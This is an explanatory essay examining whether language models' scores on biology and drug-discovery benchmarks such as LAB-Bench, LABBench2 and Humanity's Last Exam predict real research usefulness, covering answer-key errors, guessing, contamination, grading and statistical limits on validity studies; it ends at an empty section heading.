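# Do language models' scores on biology and drug-discovery benchmarks predict their usefulness in research?

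## What the benchmarks test and what usefulness would mean

A biology benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a request). Each question or task is called an item, and the score is usually the share of items a model gets right. Biology benchmarks now cover laboratory methods, genetics, virology, medicinal chemistry and several steps of drug development. Companies publish scores when they release a model, and many readers take a high score as a sign that the model will help scientists find medicines. Whether those readers are right depends on what the items test and what counts as help.

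### Kinds of item

The plainest sort of item is multiple choice. Here is an invented one:

> A student uses PCR, a method for copying a chosen stretch of DNA, on six samples. A seventh tube, the control, holds all the reagents but no sample. All seven tubes give a band of the expected size. What is the most likely explanation?
>
> (a) The copying enzyme was inactive.
> (b) A shared reagent contained stray DNA.
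> (c) The samples held too little DNA.
> (d) The reaction stopped too early.

The answer is (b), and a computer can mark it by comparing one letter with an answer key. But the item draws attention to the control tube and gives the model four explanations, one of which is the best. In the laboratory, the student has to notice the seventh band, decide whether the other six results are usable and work out which bottle to throw away.

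Open-ended items need a rubric, a list of criteria each worth some points. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a set of 750 tasks from OpenAI and Tacit Labs, gives a full example. The model receives data on which genes are active at each spot across a slice of a cervical tumour. It has to sort the spots into four groups, name the main cell type in each and recommend one or two targeted therapies for the patient. Identifying two of the groups as tumour earns 10 points. Naming the protein TROP2 as a possible target earns 3, and suggesting one particular drug earns 6 if the response also acknowledges that the drug is not yet standard care for this cancer. The rubric has 18 criteria worth 76 points in total, and a response needs 70% to pass. A response that got the whole analysis right and named every target, but did nothing more, would fail with 51 points.

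Other tasks suit an agent, meaning a language model that can run code, search and use other tools over many steps. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks in molecular cloning, which means joining pieces of DNA so that cells will copy them. The model must choose the DNA and enzymes and set out every step, and software then checks the parts and the whole procedure by simulation. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduced 100 routine tasks from the wet lab, where people or robots handle cells, chemicals and other physical samples. The tasks start from raw experimental data. OpenAI built them because everyday results include failed experiments and ambiguous images, which benchmarks drawn from the figures in published papers may miss.

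Tasks this close to daily work are fairly new. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds from conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

### From a target to a medicine

Drug discovery begins with a disease and a target, often a protein whose activity researchers hope to block or increase. Hughes, Rees and colleagues (2011), in *Principles of early drug discovery*, estimate that going from idea to launch takes 12 to 15 years and costs more than $1 billion. A team must first decide which target has enough evidence behind it to justify the expense. For instance, some mutations in a sodium channel called NaV1.7 leave people unable to feel pain, and others make them feel too much of it, which suggests the channel as a target for painkillers. A model that reads papers and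 genetic databases well might help a team weigh such evidence.

Next the team looks for a molecule that acts on the target. A company might screen from 200,000 to more than a million compounds, keep the few that are still active in a second test, and then spend years modifying them. Hughes and colleagues describe one such programme against a cell receptor. The early compounds also acted on too many other receptors. The chemists changed a part they all shared, which largely fixed this, but some of the improved compounds still acted on hERG, a potassium channel that the heart depends on, and too little of them reached the blood when rats took them by mouth. Further rounds produced a compound that stayed potent, had much less effect on hERG and reached the blood of rats and dogs. In every round, someone had to choose which few variants to make and test next. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists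 identify promising drug candidates?*, also from November 2026, introduced a benchmark in which models make that choice.

Before testing a compound in people, the team tests it in animals and must choose the species and doses. Researchers set the doses for toxicity studies as multiples of the effective dose, so they need to know how strongly the compound acts on the animal's version of the target. A model could help by gathering what is known about differences between species and by pointing out a dose range that makes no sense.

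Clinical trials come next. According to *Step 3* of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) guide to drug development, Phase 1 trials involve 20 to 100 people and mainly study safety and dose. Phase 2 trials involve up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 trials involve 300 to 3,000. About 70% of the drugs that enter Phase 1 get through it, compared with 33% for Phase 2 and 25 to 30% for Phase 3, so roughly six in a hundred get through all three. Trial designers decide who may take part, how many people they need and what dose to give. A model might help them match patients to the drug's mechanism.

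In each of these cases, researchers must choose the next experiment or compound based on incomplete evidence. These decisions require some of the same knowledge as the PCR question above but otherwise have little in common with it.

### A prediction from 2024

FutureHouse, an organisation that aims to automate scientific research, linked scores to usefulness more boldly than most. In 2024 it announced *LAB-Bench*, a set of multiple-choice questions on research tasks such as reading figures and searching databases. It predicted that a model would have to do about as well as humans on every part to be a valuable scientific collaborator, though that alone would not be enough. The benchmark also had 41 harder questions, the Cloning Scenarios, which FutureHouse expected to take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes each. It wrote that high accuracy on these was "likely a sufficient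 condition" for a system to add value to the work of human molecular biologists. It thought high accuracy might even be necessary, because it was hard to imagine a useful assistant that could not answer them.

A model that answered the Cloning Scenarios well but gave molecular biologists no benefit would disprove the claim that high accuracy is sufficient. But people could dispute whether a given model met those conditions, because FutureHouse's announcement set no threshold for "high accuracy" and no measure of added value.

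Models reached the human scores quickly. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models on eight benchmarks or parts of benchmarks. Without any tools, the best models beat the reported expert scores on the Cloning Scenarios, the biology questions of GPQA (a graduate-level science test), and the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test. On the virology test, OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as the experts. Three older question sets showed signs of saturation, with the leading models too near the top to be told apart. These results are now dated, since OpenAI's wet-lab benchmark of November 2026 compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, both several generations newer than o3.

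If FutureHouse was right, models of real value to molecular biologists may have existed since 2025, but there are reasons for caution. The human score on the Cloning Scenarios was easy to beat. FutureHouse admitted that its evaluators often did not find the questions worth their time, so trained molecular biologists might do considerably better. It also saw some models score above chance by guessing on the easier questions and declining the rest. Justen cautioned more generally about the results that "most benchmarks still measure what models know, not what they can do."

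### Two kinds of validity

Justen's caveat is partly about construct validity, a term from psychological testing for whether a test measures the ability its makers claim it does. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a person's height can be measured directly, but a construct such as mathematical reasoning can be measured only through its effects on test scores. Skill at planning experiments is also a construct, and a benchmark presented as a test of it may in fact measure recall of textbook facts.

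One way to check whether a benchmark measures the ability it is named for is to see whether it ranks models similarly to other benchmarks of that ability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 general benchmarks of capability and safety. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" were separate abilities and the tests captured them, two reasoning tests should rank the models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test would, but often they did not. I think the labels could still be meaningful, because developers who improve a model may improve both abilities together, and rankings could not then separate them. But the result is a reason to be wary of treating a biology score as evidence of reasoning just because the benchmark has "reasoning" in its title.

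Predictive validity is how well a measurement taken now forecasts a criterion, the real outcome that people care about, observed later. For an AI benchmark, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes it as whether the score predicts performance in real-world deployment. Drug researchers use the same term for assays, the laboratory tests that measure some property of a compound. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) define it as how closely the ranking of drug candidates on an early measure would match their ranking on a later, more definitive one, given large enough samples. This definition also works for benchmarks, which rank models instead of compounds. Either kind of test is good to the extent that its ranking agrees with the later one.

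A benchmark can have one kind of validity without the other. A knowledge quiz mislabeled as a test of reasoning could still rank models correctly by usefulness if the models that know more also help more. A correctly labeled test that measures knowledge accurately could fail to predict usefulness once all the models know enough and differ in other ways.

### Four meanings of "useful"

People who call a model useful may mean that it gives correct answers, that people perform better with it, that an experiment succeeds, or that patients end up with a better drug. A benchmark score is direct evidence only of correct answers, and only on the questions in the benchmark. It extends to a scientist's own questions only if the answer key is right, the model has not memorised the benchmark questions, and those questions resemble the scientist's.

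Even if all of this holds and a model can tell the student with the seven PCR bands about the stray DNA, the student benefits only after thinking to ask, mentioning the control tube and trusting the reply enough to act on it. A correct model also adds very little if the student would have found the same explanation in ten minutes of searching the web. Uplift is how much better people do with a model than with the internet alone. To measure it, researchers have to compare people who have the model with people who do not, as one laboratory trial did with novices. A model with a high score may provide no uplift, and a mediocre model could provide some if it caught the one mistake that its user kept making.

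Experiments depend on manual skill, reagents and living cells, so a student who understands the problem perfectly may still contaminate another batch. Success is also harder to define than it seems. A test that shows early on that a compound is toxic has helped the project, even though the compound has failed. Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, proposes avoiding this difficulty by judging a model on whether it changes which experiment a team runs, which compound goes forward or which weak programme the team ends. By that standard, a model that recommends what the team was about to do anyway has contributed nothing, however sound its advice. When a model does change a decision, one still has to find out whether the new choice was better.

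The last step, to a better drug, depends heavily on how well the assays predict results in patients. Scannell and Bosley note that researchers judge nearly every decision in drug development by the next stage, because the final outcome is years away. A screen can therefore look successful because its compounds do well in the next test, even if its results have almost no correlation with eventual approval. Such a screen does not enrich the pipeline with drugs that will work, so a model that helped a team pass it would improve the team's experimental results without leading to a better drug. Shaywitz notes that databases list more than a million molecules with known activity against some biological target, while marketed drugs number only in the thousands.

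The correlation with benchmark scores can weaken at each step along this path. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that across many models, benchmark scores correlate at 0.7 with how well the models' users perform, user performance at 0.7 with experimental success, and experimental success at 0.7 with the quality of the resulting drugs. Each correlation is strong by most standards. But if the relationships are linear and each outcome depends on earlier ones only through the one immediately before it, benchmark scores correlate with drug quality at only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34.

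Nobody can yet measure that last figure for current models. According to the FDA, a Phase 2 trial can last two years and a Phase 3 trial up to four. In about eighteen months, o3 went from the top of Justen's virology comparison to several generations behind. By the time trial results show whether a model's advice led to a better drug, the researchers who took the advice will probably be using another model.

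## From a question to a score: answer keys, formats and memorised material

To produce a benchmark score, people have to write each question and its answer, decide how to present the question to the model, and set the marking rules. A mistake at any of these stages changes the score even though the model is the same. LAB-Bench shows most of these problems, partly because its successor, LABBench2, tried to fix them.

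### The questions in LAB-Bench

LAB-Bench has 2,457 questions in eight categories. Models must find facts in papers (LitQA2), their supplementary files (SuppQA) and databases (DbQA), read figures (FigQA) and tables (TableQA), manipulate biological sequences such as DNA (SeqQA), work on laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA), and answer the 41 Cloning Scenarios. FutureHouse chose the multiple-choice format because in 2024 it did not trust models to grade written answers in most of these categories.

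At launch, every available model did much worse than the human evaluators, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet narrowly beat them on one measure of table reading. The comparison favoured the humans, who could use any tool except AI chatbots, while the models had no tools. Only the humans, for example, could open a database to answer a question about one of its entries. FutureHouse expected models with the right tools to catch up in some categories. The comparison was fairer for questions about figures, which can be read without tools, and almost every model performed near chance on those.

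In an invented example in the style of ProtocolQA, the question writer takes a published PCR protocol and raises the temperature of the step where primers (short pieces of DNA that mark where copying should start) attach to the sample. The model is told that a researcher followed the altered protocol and got no product, and it has to choose the change that would fix the problem. The answer key is "lower the temperature of the attachment step", and the other three options are wrong.

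### Wrong answers in the key

This key could be wrong from the start. Long primers can attach at fairly high temperatures, so if the protocol uses long ones, the altered version may still work. For LABBench2, Laurent and colleagues told question writers to introduce an error that would cause an unambiguous failure, and outside and in-house experts reviewed the questions over several rounds. But the failure is only a prediction unless someone runs the altered protocol.

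Some published answer keys contain plain mistakes. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) cites a question from MMLU, a widely used general-knowledge benchmark, that asks for a biotic (living) factor that could affect a population's growth. The answer marked correct is the destruction of the ozone layer, although another option is a fall in animal food. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports that an automated audit of a clinical calculation benchmark marked 279 of 1,047 answers (26.6%) as likely errors.

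The best-known dispute is over Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, about 18% of them in biology, medicine or chemistry. In 2025 FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to check the biology and chemistry answers against the published literature. It judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

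The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, replied in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). In their own audit, students from leading US universities worked through a sample of 200 questions, which gave an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions gave about 18%. The makers pointed out that this would rise to 25% if one dissenting reviewer were enough to count a question as disputed, a rule they described as close to FutureHouse's method. They also argued that reviewers sometimes miss an old paper that settles the answer, that some answer keys rest on contributors' own experiments, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

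The point about single reviewers would explain about seven of the eleven percentage points between 18% and 29%, but nearly one question in five would still be in dispute. An answer key based on someone's unpublished experiments may well be right, but when a model's answer differs from it, an outsider can't tell whether the model or the key is wrong.

The exam's admission rule probably raised the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Contributors had to try each question on leading models first, and a question generally could not go forward if the models' answers matched the key. A question with a wrong key passes this test easily, because a model that gives the true answer appears to fail. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys and that models can solve 80% of the sound ones. Then 190 sound questions survive along with nearly all of the 50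 faulty ones, and the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21%. Reviewers could catch these later, but the exam's makers did not expect them to verify every solution in full. After release, the makers offered rewards for reports of errors. For *HLE-Verified* (2026), experts with master's degrees and doctorates checked the questions again and repaired faulty ones.

Faulty questions also turned up among the hardest items in *BioEVAL*, a bioengineering benchmark from September 2026. Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues collected 380 multiple-choice questions from 22 research groups and tested 21 models on them. They then mixed the 20 questions that the fewest models answered correctly with 20 that every model answered correctly, and sent them to experts from other groups without saying which were which. The experts wanted to revise or remove 16 of the hard questions and 5 of the easy ones.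 Many of their complaints about the hard ones concerned ambiguous wording, unclear superlatives or a second defensible answer.

Ye and colleagues withheld those 21 questions and reported results on the remaining 359. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 90%, but some of that figure is due to the removal of questions after the audit. If the model had answered the 5 easy questions correctly and missed all 16 hard ones, its score on the original 380 would have been about 86%. The audit did not cover the other 340 questions, so more faulty ones may remain. Most models did worse on the 164 questions about experiments than on the 195 about concepts. The audit is a reason for some caution about this result too, because experimental questions were overrepresented among the 20 hardest.

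Looking at the questions that models miss is an easy way to find errors in an answer key. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, did this systematically with the responses of 114 models on seven general benchmarks. Item response theory is a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. If strong models keep missing a question that weak ones get right, the key may be wrong. Of the 200 questions that their method ranked as most suspicious, 95% were faulty. Some of the errors arose because the makers of newer benchmarks had copied labels from older datasets without checking them.

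### What a wrong key costs

Suppose a model with a true accuracy of 90% takes a test of 100 four-option questions, and the answer key is wrong for 10 of them, chosen at random. On average, the model earns 81 points on the 90 correctly keyed questions. On the other 10, it gives the true answer nine times and gets no credit. Its one wrong answer has a one in three chance of matching the key. Its expected score is therefore 81.3%, which implies an error rate of 18.7%, nearly twice the true rate of 10%.

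In general, if *a* is the true accuracy, *e* the share of wrong keys and *k* the number of options, then

expected score = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*/(*k* − 1).

A model that answered every question correctly would score 90% on this test. A model that scored 96% must have given several of the wrong answers in the key, perhaps because it had memorised them or had learned the same misconceptions as the question writers.

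Errors in the answer key also make models' scores more alike. A model with a true accuracy of 95% makes half as many mistakes as the one with 90%, but it would score 85.7%, so its measured error rate would be only about a quarter lower. The better model still scores higher on average, but the smaller gap makes it easier for chance to reverse the order.

A November 2026 audit of medical questions gives a rough idea of how much wrong answer keys affect scores. For *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 examined 612 answer keys, mostly for questions on which leading models disagreed or which all twelve tested models had missed. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, then checked every objection, and 125 survived. Dropping those questions raised every model's score by two to three points but changed the ranking only by breaking one tie. This suggests that wrong keys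 distort scores more than rankings, and rankings matter more for predicting which model will be more useful. However, the audit relied on models, which may share misconceptions with the models being tested.

### Guessing, declining and refusing

A model that guesses at random among four options has a one in four chance of getting the PCR temperature question right. The usual correction for guessing divides the number of wrong answers by *k* − 1, where *k* is the number of options, and subtracts the result from the number of right answers. If a model can answer 60 of 100 four-option questions without guessing and guesses the other 40, it will on average get 70 right and 30 wrong, for a corrected score of 70 − 30/3, or 60.

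This correction works only if the model guesses blindly. If it can rule out two of the four options on each of those 40 questions, it will get about 80 right in total, and the correction lowers that only to 73. Some of that credit is fair, since ruling out options takes knowledge. But the researcher with the failed PCR has no list of options to narrow down, and a model that needs one may be of little help.

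LAB-Bench also lets models decline to answer, so accuracy and precision have to be measured separately. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right, and precision is the share of its attempted answers that are right. A model that answers 10 of the 41 Cloning Scenarios and gets 6 right has 60% precision and 15% accuracy. A second model that answers all 41 and gets 20 right scores 49% on both measures. The first model has higher precision, although the second solved more than three times as many problems. Which one a scientist should prefer depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Before a month-long animal experiment, a model that declines to answer when unsure may be better.

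A model may also refuse a biology question because its safeguards treat it as dangerous. In June 2026, GPT-5.2 solved 4 of 14 cloning tasks (28.6%) in a rerun of Laurent and colleagues' LABBench2 that used code from Generality Labs. It declined about 40% of the tasks on biosecurity grounds, so it solved roughly half of those it attempted. The 28.6% fairly describes what a user would have got from GPT-5.2, but the success rate on attempted tasks is a better measure of its skill. With so few tasks, the standard error is 12.5 points, so neither figure is precise.

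The language model that graded some of the other answers also refused at times, leaving 9 of the 168 literature answers ungraded. The rerun excluded these 9 from the calculation, so they did not lower the tested model's score as its own refusals did.

### Prompts, tools and graders

The same model can get very different scores on the same questions depending on its harness, the program that sends prompts, runs tools and collects answers. In *BioMedArena*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried several harnesses with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on BixBench, a benchmark of biological data analysis. The model scored 17.1% in the basic set-up, 28.3% with one round of tool use, and 35.6% when the harness ran it several times and took the majority answer. In *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5.4 scored about 8 points higher on LitQA2 with a specialised literature search than with ordinary web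 search. Published scores are therefore hard to compare unless the set-ups match.

Open-ended questions remove the problem of guessing but make grading harder. Suppose the PCR question has no options, and a model suggests longer primers, which attach better at high temperatures. This might solve the researcher's problem, but it does not match the answer key. Another model might list five possible changes and happen to include the right one. To prevent this in their protocol questions, Laurent and colleagues instruct models to name only the most important error.

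Many benchmarks now use a language model to decide whether an answer matches the key. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* includes the grader instructions for Humanity's Last Exam, which tell the model to compare the answer with the key and not to attempt the problem. This stops the grader from overruling a correct key, but if the key is wrong, the grader will mark correct answers as incorrect.

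Wu and colleagues first use a fixed program to grade answers that should be a number or some other exact value. If the program rejects an answer, a language model grades it again, so 0.55 can pass when the key is 0.545. Because the language model grades only rejected answers, its mistakes can raise the score but not lower it. Wu and colleagues also note that reported accuracy depends on the grader, and they used the same one for every model.

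Longer texts are even harder to grade. In another part of BioEVAL, models wrote abstracts for research papers, and a program scored each one by its similarity in meaning to the real abstract. The best models averaged up to 0.72 in some subfields. But Ye and colleagues found that the real abstracts of different papers on the same research question had an average similarity of 0.43. A model could therefore get a good part of its score by writing about the right topic, even without understanding what the paper found.

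For some tasks, a program can test the answer itself. When a LABBench2 task asks for primers, the checker simulates a PCR with the model's primers and accepts any design that works. As long as the simulation is correct, the checker won't reject a sensible answer just because it is unexpected.

### Memorised questions and papers

Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or source papers in a model's training data or search results. To detect it, FutureHouse published 80% of LAB-Bench and kept the other 20% private. A model that has memorised the public questions should do better on them than on the private ones.

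The gap between public and private scores can be small even when a model has memorised many of the public questions. If it has memorised a share *m* of them and would get a share *a* of the rest right, its public score is *m* + (1 − *m*)*a*. Suppose it scores 80% on the private questions and 88% on the public ones. Then *m* is 0.4, so the model has memorised 40% of the public questions. The gap is only eight points because the model would have got most of those questions right anyway. The check hardly works for small categories. The private fifth of the Cloning Scenarios is about eight questions, so one lucky answer would move the private score by 12 points.

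Keeping questions private also doesn't protect against memorised papers. If a question asks for a result from a particular paper, a model trained on that paper may recall the result without searching for it. This is harmless if the user wants a well-known fact, but the model can't recall a paper that came out last week. Laurent and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in their database questions by asking for obscure details that a model was unlikely to have learned.

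Many of the protocols in LABBench2 come from public sources, so an agent with web search could also find the original of a protocol, compare it with the altered version and spot the changed temperature without knowing why it matters. It could not do this for the protocols that experts supplied from their own unpublished work. Humanity's Last Exam checked for questions that models could answer only with search, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online.

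### Why scores fell on LABBench2

Laurent and colleagues announced LABBench2 in February 2026 as a harder test, because models had reached or passed human level on parts of the old one. The May 2026 version of the paper lists 1,912 tasks, none of them multiple choice. Models often have to find the right paper before they can read a figure in it. DNA sequences may be supplied in a file, or the model may have to look them up. The database questions cover 43 sources, the protocols are longer, and the cloning tasks require a complete procedure. New categories cover patents, clinical trials and the reasons experts excluded a study from a systematic review.

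Every model that Laurent and colleagues compared did worse on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench, in every family of tasks that the two share. The reported differences range from −26% to −46%. These are best read as percentage points, because they are differences between two accuracy scores. A model that scored 80% on LAB-Bench would therefore score 34% to 54% on LABBench2.

Laurent and colleagues attribute the fall to more realistic tasks, including open answers, retrieval and files. They did not measure each cause separately, but their results allow some rough estimates.

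The loss of lucky guesses cannot explain the whole drop. Even a model that guessed every answer would lose only 25 points when the four options were removed, and a model that could answer 60% of the questions without guessing would lose 10. The options may also have helped models that could pick out a right answer but not produce one, which would add to the drop.

Retrieval seems to matter a great deal, at least for figures and tables. LABBench2 poses these questions in three ways, and an undated leaderboard from Laurent and colleagues, whose newest models are from early 2026, gives the best score for each:

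| | Model receives the image | Model receives the whole paper | Model must find the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 66.3% | 64.4% | 42.6% |
| Tables | 95.0% | 88.0% | 70.0% |

GPT-5.2 had all three of the best scores on figures. Its score fell by about 2 points when it had to pick the figure out of the paper, and by another 22 when it also had to find the paper. The best scores on tables come from three different models, so the differences are less exact, but having to find the paper lowered the best score by about 18 points. A model that scores 95% on tables without answer options can have lost at most five points from their removal.

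File handling looks like a minor cause. On sequence questions, models did only slightly better with the sequence in the prompt than in a file. On cloning tasks, where sequences often run to 3,000 letters or more, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 with tools did better with files. Models did very badly when they had to look up the sequence themselves.

Harder science is the remaining explanation, but nobody can work out its share from these results. Longer protocols and complete cloning procedures probably demand more understanding. Measuring how much more would require giving the same models the same questions with and without answer options, then comparing old and new questions in the same format. Some of the literature questions would suit the first comparison, because Laurent and colleagues reworded them from multiple-choice versions in LAB-Bench.

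The average LABBench2 score also hides large differences between tasks. The best models scored above 90% on patents and clinical trials, which leaves little room to tell newer models apart, but the best score was 45.3% on databases, 36.8% on supplementary files and 35.7% on cloning. GPT-5.2's average on the same leaderboard rose from 34.5% in its basic form to 60.9% with tools and extra reasoning effort.

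Later results cover only parts of the benchmark. In June, *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro with tools scored 62.0% on the new protocol questions, and that ChatGPT 5.3 scored 87.7% on the sequence questions of the original LAB-Bench. The newer sequence questions were still harder in September, when GPT-5.5 scored 64.75% alone and 75% with an agent system in the *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026). On database questions, the same system raised the average score of four models from 3.13% to 27.60%. The system added nothing to the models' knowledge of biology, so the 3.13% mostly reflects what data they could access and is of little use to a laboratory that gives its model access to databases.

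## How to measure whether a score predicts anything

To learn whether a benchmark predicts which model will help a scientist most, researchers have to compare its scores with outcomes in actual research. Even a benchmark with a perfect answer key and questions that no model has memorised could predict this poorly.

The direct test needs two numbers for each of many models. One is the benchmark score. The other is the result on the criterion, for instance the share of cloning experiments that succeed when scientists follow the model's plans. The correlation between them is the benchmark's predictive validity for that criterion. If *x* is the score, *y* the result, and x̄ and ȳ their averages, then

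*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √(Σ(*x* − x̄)² × Σ(*y* − ȳ)²).

Pearson's correlation between models' benchmark scores and their research results equals 1 if the results rise in a straight line with the scores, −1 if they fall in a straight line, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Many researchers prefer Spearman's correlation, which applies the same formula to the models' ranks, because scores near the top of a test rarely rise in a straight line with other measures.

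Measuring the criterion is the expensive part. If 20 different scientists work with each of ten models, the study needs 200 scientists, plus their reagents and time. The laboratory trials with novices avoided most of this cost because they measured only uplift, not whether higher-scoring models help more.

Studies in other fields have come closer to the direct test. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) cites 2025 work by Alaa and colleagues, who found that scores on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, correlate only weakly with models' clinical performance. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared scores on common-sense benchmarks with performance on other language tasks. Several of those benchmarks have been reworked to fix faults, but the reworked versions ranked the models much as the originals had and did not predict performance substantially better.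 Biology benchmarks may differ, but this result is a reason not to assume that a reworked test such as LABBench2 predicts usefulness better than its predecessor.

### Too few models

Suppose a study of ten models finds a correlation *r* of 0.6 between benchmark scores and usefulness in research. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty is to convert *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* models. Here *z* is 0.69 and the standard error is 0.38. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.89, so the benchmark might predict usefulness very well or not at all. With 50 models, the same correlation would have an interval from 0.39 to 0.75.

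Published correlations are sometimes based on even fewer models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.04 between a coding test and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and suggests that the two abilities are nearly independent. The paper's minimum was five models for each pair of benchmarks. If this pair had only five, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.87 to 0.89.

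Even these intervals are too narrow if the models are closely related. The formula assumes independent observations, but models from one company may share training data and methods, so ten of them may provide little more information than three or four unrelated ones.

### When the scores are close together

A benchmark can also lose its correlation with usefulness because the models have become more alike. To see how, put scores and usefulness on scales where each has a standard deviation of 1. The best straight line for predicting usefulness from the score then has slope *r*, and the variance it leaves unexplained is 1 − *r*². Now keep only models whose scores have a smaller standard deviation, *u*. If the line and the scatter around it stay the same, the scores explain a variance of *r*²*u*² and the total is 1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*². The new correlation is

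*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

If *r* was 0.8 and the spread of scores shrinks to 0.3 of its former size, the correlation falls to 0.24/0.65, or about 0.37. Statisticians call this range restriction. A study that needed about ten models for a good chance of detecting the original correlation would need about 55 to have the same chance of detecting the weaker one.

The slope has not changed, so a model that scored ten points higher would still be more useful by the same amount on average, but few current models would be that far apart. A weak correlation among leading models therefore does not prove that a benchmark measures the wrong thing. Whatever the reason for the weak correlation, though, the score has become a poor guide for choosing between those models.

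Saturation is worse than the formula implies, because models at the ceiling can differ in ability without differing in score. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 39 tasks that involve rerunning the analysis in a published paper. In June 2026, several agents scored 38 out of 39 (97.4%, with a 95% interval of 87% to 99.5%) and several others scored 37 (94.9%, with an interval of 83% to 98.6%). That one-task difference is too small to justify choosing one agent over another.

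Harder questions can restore some of the spread in models' scores. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory to find which biology tasks still separate models. Many no longer did, but a set of difficult tasks still did, and recent gains were concentrated in those tasks. Scores on them are now a better choice for testing predictive validity than a benchmark's overall score.

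### Noisy scores and noisy outcomes

If the same model takes a benchmark twice, it may get different scores. Its usefulness is harder still to measure, since that depends on which scientists use it, which project they are working on and whether the cells grow that week. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between models. If *R*ₓ is the reliability of the benchmark and *R*ᵧ that of the criterion, then

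observed correlation = true correlation × √(*R*ₓ*R*ᵧ).

A good benchmark can look mediocre if a study measures usefulness unreliably. For example, if the true correlation between benchmark scores and usefulness is 0.8, the reliability of the benchmark is 0.9 and the reliability of the usefulness measure is 0.5, the observed correlation is about 0.54.

Researchers who know the reliabilities of both measures can recover the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of their product. But a laboratory choosing a model has only the noisy benchmark score, so it should use a correlation corrected only for noise in the criterion. In this example, the criterion's reliability is 0.5, so the corrected correlation is 0.54/√0.5, or 0.76.

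Reliability also falls as models become more alike, because the real differences between them shrink while the noise stays the same. If the spread in the models' true abilities shrinks to 0.3 times what it was, the benchmark with a reliability of 0.9 drops to about 0.45. Averaging the scores from several runs of the benchmark would help and is fairly cheap, but repeating a month of laboratory work with every model would be expensive.

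### Old models and new models

Few models, similar scores and noise mostly make a benchmark look worse than it is, or leave its value uncertain. Progress over time can make it look much better. Here are six imaginary models from two generations, with usefulness measured as the number of successful experiments out of 40:

| Generation | Benchmark score | Successful experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50 | 12 |
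| Old | 52 | 11 |
| Old | 54 | 10 |
| New | 80 | 32 |
| New | 82 | 31 |
| New | 84 | 30 |

The correlation between score and usefulness is 0.98 across all six models but −1 within each generation. The overall correlation is high because the new models both score higher and are more useful than the old ones, and these differences are much larger than those within a generation. A laboratory that still uses the old model with a score of 54 should switch to a new one, but the new model with the highest score is the least useful of the three.

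Real data can show the same reversal. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) found a correlation of about 0.5 between MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, across 4,576 models on a public leaderboard. In a selected group of 188 models, the correlation was −0.64. They attribute the reversal to model size, which, like release date, can create an overall correlation.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. It warned that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks that cover models with a wide range of release dates. Its data for one measure run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order.

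The remedy is to compare models released within a few months of each other, or to subtract each generation's average from its scores and outcomes before computing the correlation. Both bring back the earlier problems, because only a few companies have a leading model at any given time and those models tend to have similar scores. A study could add smaller models, or the same models with different tools and amounts of reasoning, but then many of its observations would be related. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* took model size and family into account and checked whether a prediction fitted to some families worked on a family left out of the fitting. A study of biology benchmarks could do the same.

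### Biology or general ability

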